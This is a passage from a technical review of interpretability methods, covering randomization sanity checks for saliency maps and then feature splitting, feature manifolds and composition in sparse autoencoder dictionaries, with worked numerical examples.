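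This null model keeps more of a trained network's structure than random weights do. A network that memorises random labels for thousands of pictures may still learn useful filters from the pictures, so the test isolates what the correct labels add. Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
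| Grad-CAM | Map changes, but SSIM stays high | Map breaks into separate pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | No visible change | Map changes but still marks most of the digit |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |

The guided maps did change in the second test. But a person who saw only the map from the shuffled-label network would still find it plausible, because it highlighted the digit.

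### Why multiplying by the input hides the change

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks had random weights. SSIM, the edge measure and the rank correlation without signs all reflected this similarity, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

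The multiplication causes both effects. At pixel $i$ the map has the value $x_i g_i$, where $x_i$ is the pixel's brightness and $g_i$ is the gradient. This value has size $|x_i|\,|g_i|$ and, when the brightness is positive, the same sign as $g_i$. Randomising the weights changes $g_i$ but not $x_i$, so the sizes in the two maps share the factor $|x_i|$ while the signs are unrelated.

Blank areas make the effect much stronger. Suppose 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black, with value 0, the rest are equally bright, and the gradients from the two networks are independent. Without signs, the black pixels tie for the lowest 80% of the ranks in both maps, and the bright pixels fill the top 20% in random order. On a rank scale from 0 to 1, the covariance is $0.8 \times 0.2 / 4 = 0.04$ and the variance is 0.0407, so the correlation is 0.98, compared with 0 when the signs are kept. Adebayo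 and colleagues ran a similar experiment without any network, multiplying fixed images by random numbers. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially in images with large blank areas.

A linear model with weights $w$ shows the same thing. If the weights are random, the gradient map is white noise, but Integrated Gradients gives $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$, where $\bar{x}$ is the baseline and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and this is a noisy copy of the image. (The paper has an extra factor of ½, which rescaling removes.)

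Sundararajan and Taly replied in 2018 that the sign of an attribution is meaningful in Integrated Gradients, and that the method passes the randomization test when the sign is kept. This is a fair defence of the attribution values, but it does not help people reading the many heatmaps that show only their magnitudes.

### One filter and an edge detector

Even the plain gradient can outline objects without any training, as in the earlier example of a network with one filter and a ReLU at every position. Suppose a row of pixels has brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 and the filter is (−1, 3, −1). Away from the change in brightness, each ReLU's input is 1 in the dark stretch and 3 in the bright stretch, so these ReLUs are on. At the last dark pixel the input is −1 + 3 − 3 = −1, so the ReLU is off. At the first bright pixel the input is −1 + 9 − 3 = 5, so the ReLU is on.

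The gradient at a pixel adds up the filter weights that connect it to ReLUs that are on. Far from the edge this is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1. At the last dark pixel the central weight drops out, which leaves −2, and at its two neighbours one of the outer weights drops out, which leaves 2. Without the two end pixels, the map reads

$$1,\; 2,\; -2,\; 2,\; 1,\; 1.$$

The opposite filter, (1, −3, 1), gives 0, 1, −3, 1, 0, 0. The two filters have nothing in common as detectors, but both maps mark the same edge. This doesn't happen with every filter and edge. The filter (1, 1, 1) is active everywhere and gives a flat map, and (−1, 3, −1) misses this kind of edge if the bright side is less than twice as bright as the dark one.

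In this network, guided backpropagation gives the same map as the plain gradient. The output is the sum of the ReLUs, so the backward signal reaching each one is 1, and guided backpropagation has no negative signals to remove. In a deep network, the signals have mixed signs and largely cancel in the plain gradient, which may be why the plain gradient passes the randomization test on Inception v3 even though it marks edges here. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the one-filter argument extends to stacked layers.

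Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model, and the two looked strikingly alike. Guided backpropagation and its variants, which also failed the randomization tests, produced the maps most similar to the detector's output. When the researchers blanked out everything but the edges in the input images, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM still looked much the same.

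A saliency map's resemblance to an edge detector's output is weak evidence against the method, since even a correct map of a bird would share many edges with the bird. Guided backpropagation on a trained network also leaves out much of the background that an ordinary edge detector would include. The comparison raises a greater worry about viewers. An edge detector often highlights the parts that people expect a classifier to use, so a person looking for confirmation in the picture will find it even when no classifier was involved.

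### When a map of the architecture is useful

A map that does not depend on the weights may still describe the architecture. It could then help an engineer compare what different designs do to an image before training. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomised the weights of Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and labels objects in photographs, and its maps showed a checkerboard. They treat such patterns as signs of a bias in the network's structure or equations.

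Adebayo and colleagues accept this use only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. That rules out debugging a trained model, finding unusual training examples and explaining what a model has learned about a diagnosis, which are the usual reasons to make a saliency map.

### Images with one centred object

The maps from a trained and a random network may also agree because both are right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network will therefore respond to the digit, which a trained network should also rely on. ImageNet photographs, which mostly show one object near the centre, may cause the same problem.

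In their terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which images people use to test the saliency method. They propose to measure the effect of training on the map for image $x$ across many tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x).$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the map from a network trained on task $t$, $S(x; M')$ is the map from a random network, and $\Pr(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the image comes from task $t$. If the sum includes only the ordinary task, this is the test by Adebayo and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which they knew what a correct map should look like.

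In the half-digit task, about half the MNIST images had their bottom half deleted, and a network was trained to recognise which images were incomplete. For intact digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. The difference is close to zero for a network trained to name digits.

In the added-shape task, each digit had a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing next to it. One network learned to identify the shape and another the digit, both with 99% accuracy on new images. For the same image, the guided backpropagation map highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second, and neither map looked like a random network's map.

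The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs placed side by side. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld took a ResNet-18 already trained to recognise ImageNet objects and trained it further on the pairs, to an accuracy of about 77%. Its guided map for an espresso and a baboon covered only the espresso. The maps from the original ResNet-18 and from a random one covered both photographs.

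This evidence is a set of example pictures without similarity scores, but the differences are large, with whole objects appearing or disappearing. The plain gradient behaved the same way on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, and that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

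### Different networks and different classes

Guided backpropagation maps can change with the network even though they barely change with the class. Training determines which patches of the image are missing from the map. A network trained only to classify the shape can stop responding to the digit, which then disappears from the map, while a random network still responds to both. Within one network, the maps for different classes look alike because all the class scores depend on the same remaining parts of the image.

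The original ResNet-18 fits this account, since it had learned to recognise many kinds of object and its guided map showed both photographs. A direct test would need one network with two outputs, one for the digit and one for the shape. If the account is correct, the guided maps for the two outputs should be nearly identical. Yona and Greenfeld trained a separate network for each task, so their experiment does not settle whether the account is correct.

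A guided map can therefore show that a network has learned to ignore something, but not which of the remaining objects supports a particular class.

### Noise and surviving activations

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) objects to using the first test to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues found that it conflicts with another common test, in which researchers hide the regions a map highlights and measure how much the network's confidence in the class falls.

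Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, Binder and colleagues replaced each map's 30 highest-scoring regions, one after another, with blurred copies. The networks' confidence fell further with maps from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with maps from the plain gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. In the randomization test, guided backpropagation did worse than the last three methods.

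Noise explains part of the conflict. For a patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, one factor in SSIM is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose that both variances are 0.01 and that $C$ is 0.0009, the usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1. If the patches have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.52. If they are unrelated noise, it is 0.04. The test rewards low similarity, so a method that returned new random noise every time would get an almost perfect score. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues agrees, since gradient maps compared with pure noise had an SSIM of 0.0003. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise statistically, so some of the plain gradient's good result may have nothing to do with the weights.

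The other part of the explanation is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network's processing in place. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a stretch of lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights. A correct map should therefore leave the lake blank before and after the randomisation.

Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer in a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones, and an LRP map stayed almost the same. They argue that the map should have stayed the same because the network's behaviour had changed so little.

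Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups with the same number of activations, one group ten times stronger than the other, and the strong group raises the unit's input. Binder and colleagues prove a result implying that the weak group then has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore usually dominate the map, even if all the layers above it have random weights.

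These arguments are convincing for a partly randomised network but less so for the last stage, when no trained layer remains. Guided backpropagation failed at that stage too. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the hiding test produces unnatural images and that its results depend on how one alters them. Blurring also removes edges, so in a photograph with one object, a map of the object's outline could score well regardless of which class it was meant to explain. The experiment did not include an edge detector, which would have been a useful comparison.

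Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's parameters. They would use the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects a map, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Two repaired tests

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two new versions of the test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) examined them in more detail. The Smooth version reduces noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that no trained early layers remain.

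The Efficient version does not compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the values in each map into bins and computes the entropy of the result,

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread out. The score is the relative increase after all the weights become random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

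where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map from the random network. If 90% of the pixels start in one bin and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.325. If randomization makes the split even, the entropy rises to 0.693 and the score is 1.13.

Noise reduction made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise explains a small part of that gap. The Efficient version reversed the original ranking and put guided backpropagation above the plain gradient.

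The image-recovery account suggests why randomization raises the entropy of guided backpropagation's maps more than that of the plain gradient's. A trained network's guided map is blank in many places, while a random network's map fills in the whole picture, which spreads out the values and raises the entropy. The plain gradient is noisy in both networks, so its entropy can change less. If so, the Efficient version gives guided backpropagation a better score for copying more of the image. Entropy also doesn't depend on where the values are, so the high values could move from the bird to the sky without changing the score.

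Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by checking whether each gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the new versions between 0.53 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Many of the differences were too small to matter. No saliency method was consistently best, and in some settings randomly generated maps did not come last.

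Every saliency method's maps changed to some degree when the weights were randomized, so all the methods, including guided backpropagation, pass a yes-or-no test of whether the maps change. That test therefore rules out very little. Tests that measure how much the maps change produce different rankings of the methods.

The result also depends on the network. When Padmanabhan and colleagues applied four saliency methods to three object detectors, the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of method. Guided backpropagation behaved like the plain gradient in EfficientDet-D0 because its special rule applies only at ReLUs, and this detector has none. In Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation seemed to fail the test partly because the maps from before and after randomization both contained a checkerboard pattern, and they scored as similar on SSIM even though the pattern had shifted across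 the image. These comparisons used only 15 images.

### How researchers use the tests in 2025 and 2026

Weight randomization has become a routine check. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as one measure of whether an explanation reflects the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats both randomization tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a map can depend on the model and still be useless for the task. Recent papers randomize different layers and compare maps in different ways, and these choices affect the conclusion.

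*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, randomised a network in stages and compared the maps for 40 photographs of apple leaves. After the final layer was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad's correlation was 0.81 after the next block was randomised, then fell to 0.32, and was 0.26 once the whole network was random. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test because low-level image structure determines much of its map. But image structure is the same at every stage, so it cannot explain the drop from 0.81 to 0.32. The trained earlier blocks probably kept the map stable until they were randomised too, as Binder and colleagues would predict.

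The same caution applies to *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which randomised only the last three layers of VGG-16. Maps from SplitLRP, a method the paper tests, barely changed (rank correlation of about 1.00). Because this test leaves every convolutional layer trained, it cannot show whether a map depends on those layers. The paper cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and reasonably uses the test only alongside other evidence.

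The similarity measure can also mislead, because cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values, even unrelated ones. If the values in two unrelated maps average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their cosine similarity is about $1/(1 + 0.2^2) = 0.96$. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image classifier that produces its own explanation maps. After full randomization, the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which on its own looks like a clear failure. But the rank correlation was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

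*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers picked at random and measures the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps before and after. Using the absolute value creates a different problem, because a map in which every sign had flipped would count as unchanged.

Randomizing the whole network and comparing the maps with several measures gives a clearer answer. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces a method that searches for a mask of pixels sufficient to preserve a network's output. The masks looked like the output of an edge detector, so the paper compared masks from a trained network and a fully random one on 100 ImageNet photographs. The correlation between them was 0.28, and the selected regions overlapped by only 4%. This is good evidence that the masks are not simply edges, because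 edges would have been the same for both networks. Measuring how much of the difference is due to noise in the search would also require the overlap between two runs on the same trained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for turning such comparisons into statistical tests. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found apparently meaningful activity because they had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper warns that interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations for random networks.

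Under this proposal, researchers would state the finding as a number and compute the same number for many randomised networks. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Researchers could also use other null models, such as a network with one random block or a partly trained one, depending on the question.

A researcher could measure what share of a saliency map falls on the diseased part of a leaf, then check whether the trained network's share is higher than that of nearly all the random networks. This would replace measuring how much the map changes. If one large spot fills the photograph, the random networks will score well too, so the test would show no effect of training. The researcher would then need photographs in which the spot is small or off to one side.

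## Feature splitting: one latent becomes several as the dictionary grows

Randomization tests change the network and keep the method fixed. Researchers can also keep the network fixed and train several sparse autoencoders on it that differ only in dictionary size. Where a small dictionary has one latent, a larger one often has several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting.

### From one base64 latent to many

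Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting throughout their dictionaries for a 512-neuron layer. In a smaller dictionary, a single latent fired on all base64 text. With 4,096 latents, it split into three, which together seemed to cover the same tokens. With 16,384, it split into many more.

Two of the three were easy to describe, since one fired mostly on letters and the other on digits. They predicted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much lower scores to digits. This is probably because two digits in a row normally form one token, so a single-digit token is usually followed by something else.

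The third latent had no obvious rule. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Base64 writes every three characters of ordinary text as four, so the researchers could decode the strings that activated each latent most. Only the third latent's strings contained readable text once decoded, a distinction nobody had been looking for.

Latents for common words split even further. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context. The 512-latent dictionary had one for "the" in mathematical prose, which made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The 16,384-latent dictionary had one for "the" in machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for abstract algebra, which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".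 Latents from the smaller dictionary sometimes merged as well as split, so the splits did not form a neat tree.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary size were unlimited, but they didn't say how many features it would contain. In their picture, the model packs similar true features into tight clusters, and a small dictionary covers each cluster with fewer, less specific latents. The choice of dictionary size would then matter less than it seems. They didn't commit to this picture, and later in the paper they suggested that some features may be continuous, with no unique description as a finite list, and that the question of the correct number of features "may not be well-posed".

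### Chemical elements and London boroughs

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for concepts missing from smaller ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no nearby match in the smallest. Enlarging a dictionary can therefore both split existing latents and add new concepts. Researchers can try to separate these effects by moving latents from one dictionary into another, a method called stitching.

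Templeton and colleagues then examined which concepts get their own latent. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had one, and rarely mentioned elements did not. The same held for cities, animals and foods. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents (those that ever fire). The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was slightly below one mention per 12 million tokens.

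A missing latent is therefore weak evidence about the model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. How often a concept appears in the data affects whether it gets a latent, even when the model knows the concept.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Splitting could happen for at least three reasons, which predict different things:

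- The model has finer features, and larger dictionaries resolve them. Splitting should then stop once every true feature has a latent, and the narrower latents should have different effects on the model's output.
- The sparsity objective rewards narrow latents. Splitting should then occur even in synthetic data with a few known features, and a method with a different objective should not show it.
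- The model has a continuous feature, and the dictionary cuts it into pieces. Splitting should then have no natural stopping point. Neighbouring latents should cover neighbouring stretches of one curve or surface, with boundaries that mean nothing in particular.

As with the Arabic-script latent, the best evidence comes from effects on the model's predictions. For example, the digit latent's low scores for digits show that the model treats digits in base64 differently from letters, even if one doubts the dictionary.

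The hundred latents for "the" are harder to judge. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, with the sparsity penalty forcing the two into one latent. Bricken and colleagues accept that this may happen, but they suspect that the model also has some dedicated features for such pairs. If the model only represented the two separately, it would score each possible next word by adding a score for how often it follows "the" to a score for how often it appears in physics. A dedicated feature can make a sharper prediction than that sum. This may explain why a model would learn such features, but it does not show that the model learned a hundred of them.

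### Why the sparsity penalty favours narrow latents

A small example shows how splitting can hide a general feature that is really there. Suppose that every dog in the data activates a "dog" direction with strength 1, and also one of ten breed directions with strength 0.5, all at right angles to each other. Let the sparsity penalty be $\lambda = 0.1$ and ignore the slight shrinkage that it causes. Three possible dictionaries then have these losses for each dog:

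| Dictionary | Latents | Squared error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| "Dog" and ten breeds | 11 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ten latents, each combining "dog" with one breed | 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The middle row describes exactly how the data were made. But the last row uses one fewer latent and has a lower loss, because a combined latent has strength $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$, while the two separate ones add up to 1.5. As the dictionary grows from one latent to ten, ten narrow latents replace the "dog" latent, even though the data still contain a "dog" direction.

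Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves a more general version. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another is active, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. For example, a "labrador" latent cannot coexist with a "dog" latent that fires on every labrador. So the absence of such nested latents is not evidence that the model lacks hierarchies.

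Real dictionaries seem to meet this condition. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, and found no violations on text like the autoencoder's training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words, which rarely fires on English text, fired so often on French that it was on whenever a particular grammatical latent was. The lack of nesting comes from fitting the dictionary to one dataset and can disappear on another.

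By the same reasoning, the penalty favors adding a latent for each activation vector when dictionary size is unlimited. Suppose two perpendicular latents with strengths 3 and 4 describe a vector. Their total penalty is $7\lambda$. A single latent pointing straight at the vector would describe it just as accurately with strength 5 and a penalty of only $5\lambda$. Dorrell shows that, without a size limit, one latent per data point is an optimal solution. Fewer are enough only if several points lie on the same ray from the dictionary's offset, or some lie so close to the offset that they need no latent.

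This counts heavily against the conjecture of an idealised set. An unlimited dictionary would return a catalogue of the data, with separate latents for combinations of features that the model may represent independently. The proof assumes ideal optimisation and the simplest kind of sparsity penalty, and no one trains dictionaries near that limit. The proof also doesn't show that any particular split, such as the one in base64, is false. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also shows that a finer dictionary can improve the objective without recovering more features. In one example, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best possible dictionary with two.

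### A method that stops growing

If the objective causes splitting, another objective might avoid it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method divides the model's weight matrices into simple pieces and learns which ones matter for each input. It must be possible to remove any combination of the other pieces without changing the output much.

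That requirement penalizes splitting. Suppose the method replaced one real piece with a hundred narrow ones and marked only one as important for each input. Training would sometimes leave many of the other 99 switched on, and together they would ruin the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their method with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of live latents grew roughly in proportion when they enlarged the transcoders from about 4,000 latents to 32,000. Their own method used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces at every capacity they tried, from half to four times the usual, with about the same accuracy and sparsity.

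They also looked for splits directly, counting two latents or pieces as a match if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. Of the latents in the smaller transcoder, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of the pieces of weights. The low figure for pieces may not show that they split less, because many of them may have had no match at all. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their method with a different random seed, the average piece's best match had a similarity of only 0.48, below the 0.5 threshold.

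The flat count is better evidence, because it shows that this model can be decomposed without the number of pieces continuing to grow. But counting pieces of weights is different from counting patterns of activations, since one piece of a weight matrix can act on many patterns. The poor match between seeds is also a reason not to treat the 7,000 pieces as the true parts of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct set.

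### Points on a circle

Some concepts have no obvious parts. Hours of the day and days of the week, for example, run in cycles, which a model might represent as circles in its activation space. Researchers call a curve or surface that represents a concept in this way a feature manifold. How would a dictionary represent one?

Take points on a circle of radius 1 and let one latent be active at a time, with any strength. Suppose that the nearest latent direction is at an angle $\theta$ from the point. The best strength is $\cos\theta$, which leaves a squared error of

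$$1 - \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta.$$

With $n$ evenly spaced directions, neighbours are $2\pi/n$ apart, so the worst-placed point is halfway between two of them, at an angle of $\pi/n$. The errors are:

| Latents | Worst squared error, $\sin^2(\pi/n)$ | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the error to roughly a quarter, but the error never reaches zero, so no dictionary size is the right one. A researcher who found eight latents might name them after eight parts of the day, but the boundaries would come from the number of latents, and rotating all eight by ten degrees would work equally well.

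The sparsity setting matters too. If two latents can be active at once, four of them (up, down, left and right) reproduce every point exactly, but their strengths add up to 1.27 on average, versus about 1 for a single well-placed latent. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a dozen directions with one active at a time already have a lower loss than these four. The circle is in the model, and the sparsity penalty favors splitting it into many latents, so the explanations from sparsity and continuous features can both be true.

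### When latents pile up on common features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. They worried less about the extra latents than about the dictionary missing rare features. A rare feature gets no latent if another latent on a common circle reduces the loss more than a first latent on the rare feature would.

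Their model treats training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. The $i$-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and its loss with $n_i$ latents is proportional to $n_i^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that rare features are very rare, and a small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping for a long time. At the best division, one more latent would bring the same gain on every feature that has any, so $n_i$ is proportional to the frequency raised to the power $1/(1+\beta)$. The number of features with at least one latent then grows as

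$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta, \\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha. \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents represent only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents represented 3 million features. The other 97 million latents all represented the manifold.

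Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries behave like this. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. However, they measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these dictionaries in the harmless case. Splitting also distorts how often latents fire, so neither estimate is reliable. The threshold for chemical elements does not help much. The model predicts that it falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the harmless case and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the other, and the observed $1/N$ is close to either prediction if the corresponding $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is small.

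Michaud and colleagues found their strongest evidence against a pile-up in features that vary in strength. When the points lay at different distances from the centre, the autoencoders stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. The encoder may explain this, because a latent with a fixed threshold cannot pick out a narrow slice at every distance. With a threshold of 0.92, for example, a latent fires within about 23 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1, within about 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. TopK autoencoders have no fixed threshold, so they might still cut such features into slices, but the experiments on these shapes used only ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders.

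They also looked for crowded latents in Gemma Scope and found few whose decoder directions nearly coincided. This search would detect only very fine slicing. If eight latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and it takes 26 latents to raise that above 0.97.

### Days, years and colours in Llama

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), reports a more direct test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The researchers first looked for curves in the model's activations without using a sparse autoencoder. They varied one concept at a time in a fixed sentence and plotted the activations along their main directions of variation. Days of the week formed a loop, and temperatures, ages and colours also formed smooth shapes.

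Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions gradually, so positions on the curve affect the output. This gradual change is weaker evidence for a continuous feature, since gradually mixing two separate features could also produce it.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders of five designs on the same layer. A compact dictionary would cover a curve with only as many latents as the number of dimensions the curve occupies. None of the designs did this on average. The latents acted as overlapping local detectors, and reconstruction kept improving as latents were added well beyond that number. This suggests that the result with two latents per dimension does not carry over to a real model, although these dictionaries also had to represent everything else in the text.

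Most of the autoencoders had some latents for the decade of a year and others that fired on every tenth year, apparently for the last digit. Some of these boundaries follow the way people write numbers rather than dividing a smooth line arbitrarily. Finer features and continuous features may both explain how a single concept splits.

### When the parts are easy to regroup

Splitting does little harm if a researcher can find all the parts and combine them. Together, the three base64 latents cover the original latent's tokens, so a monitor for base64 only has to check whether any of the three fires. The same check works when a latent for words that start with "L" splits into one for capitals and one for lower case. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the parts of the San Francisco latent are easy to find because they have similar decoder directions.

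Similarity between decoder directions is a poor guide to which latents represent pieces of the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of sorting nine latents that they knew belonged to colours, days or temperatures. Sorting by decoder similarity did not recover the three groups. Sorting by which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked much better. Using one such measure, they also found a group that nobody had labelled, for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call regrouping unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

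Feature splitting is most likely to mislead researchers who don't know that other latents represent the same concept. Someone who switches off only the base64 latent for letters may see the model continue to predict base64 and conclude that the model does not rely on the concept. When latents lie along a curve, boosting one can push the activations off the curve instead of along it. The number of latents per concept is also misleading. If a dictionary has a hundred latents for "the" and none for a rare chemical element, that mostly reflects how often each word appears in the text.

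## Composition: independent concepts combined in one latent

In composition, one latent represents several concepts that could vary independently, such as a colour and a shape. This often occurs together with feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several latents. For example, when a "blue" latent splits into "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", each new latent also represents a shape. Because the sparsity penalty favours such latents, a dictionary may contain them even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

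### Three colours and three shapes

Suppose a model processes pictures of single objects. Each object is red, green or blue, and is a circle, a square or a triangle. The model has one true feature for each colour and each shape, and their six directions are perpendicular and have length 1. A blue square gives the activation vector $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$.

Six latents can match the six true features, in which case each picture activates two of them. Nine latents can instead cover the nine combinations, so that each picture activates only one. Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly, but the combined latents have a lower penalty, as they did for dogs and breeds, even though none of them matches a true feature. For a blue square, the two separate latents have a total strength of 2, while the combined latent, which points along $(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$,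 has a strength of $\sqrt{2}$. This lowers the penalty from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$.

Training favors combining two concepts in one latent even more strongly when the autoencoder limits the number of active latents, because one active latent replaces two. In a TopK autoencoder, the spare latent can represent something else in the picture.

A small dictionary limits composition. Six combined latents would leave three of the nine combinations without their own latent, and for small $\lambda$ the extra reconstruction error outweighs the reduction in the penalty. Enlarging the dictionary from six latents to nine can therefore replace the true features with combinations, even though the model and the data stay the same.

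The number of combinations grows quickly. If an object has five attributes with ten possible values each, the options include:

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per value | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Two pairs of attributes combined, the fifth separate | 210 | 3 | 3.83 |
| One latent per full combination | 100,000 | 1 | 2.24 |

If all values are equally likely, each latent in the last row fires on one input in 100,000. In real text, some combinations are common and most are very rare, so a sparse autoencoder would probably learn combined latents for the common cases and more general ones for the rest.

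### How an encoder detects a combination

A combined latent only saves anything if it stays off for other blue objects. This takes some care, because every blue object has a component along the "blue square" direction. The encoder can solve the problem with a bias:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,(x_{\text{blue}} + x_{\text{square}} - 1)\big),$$

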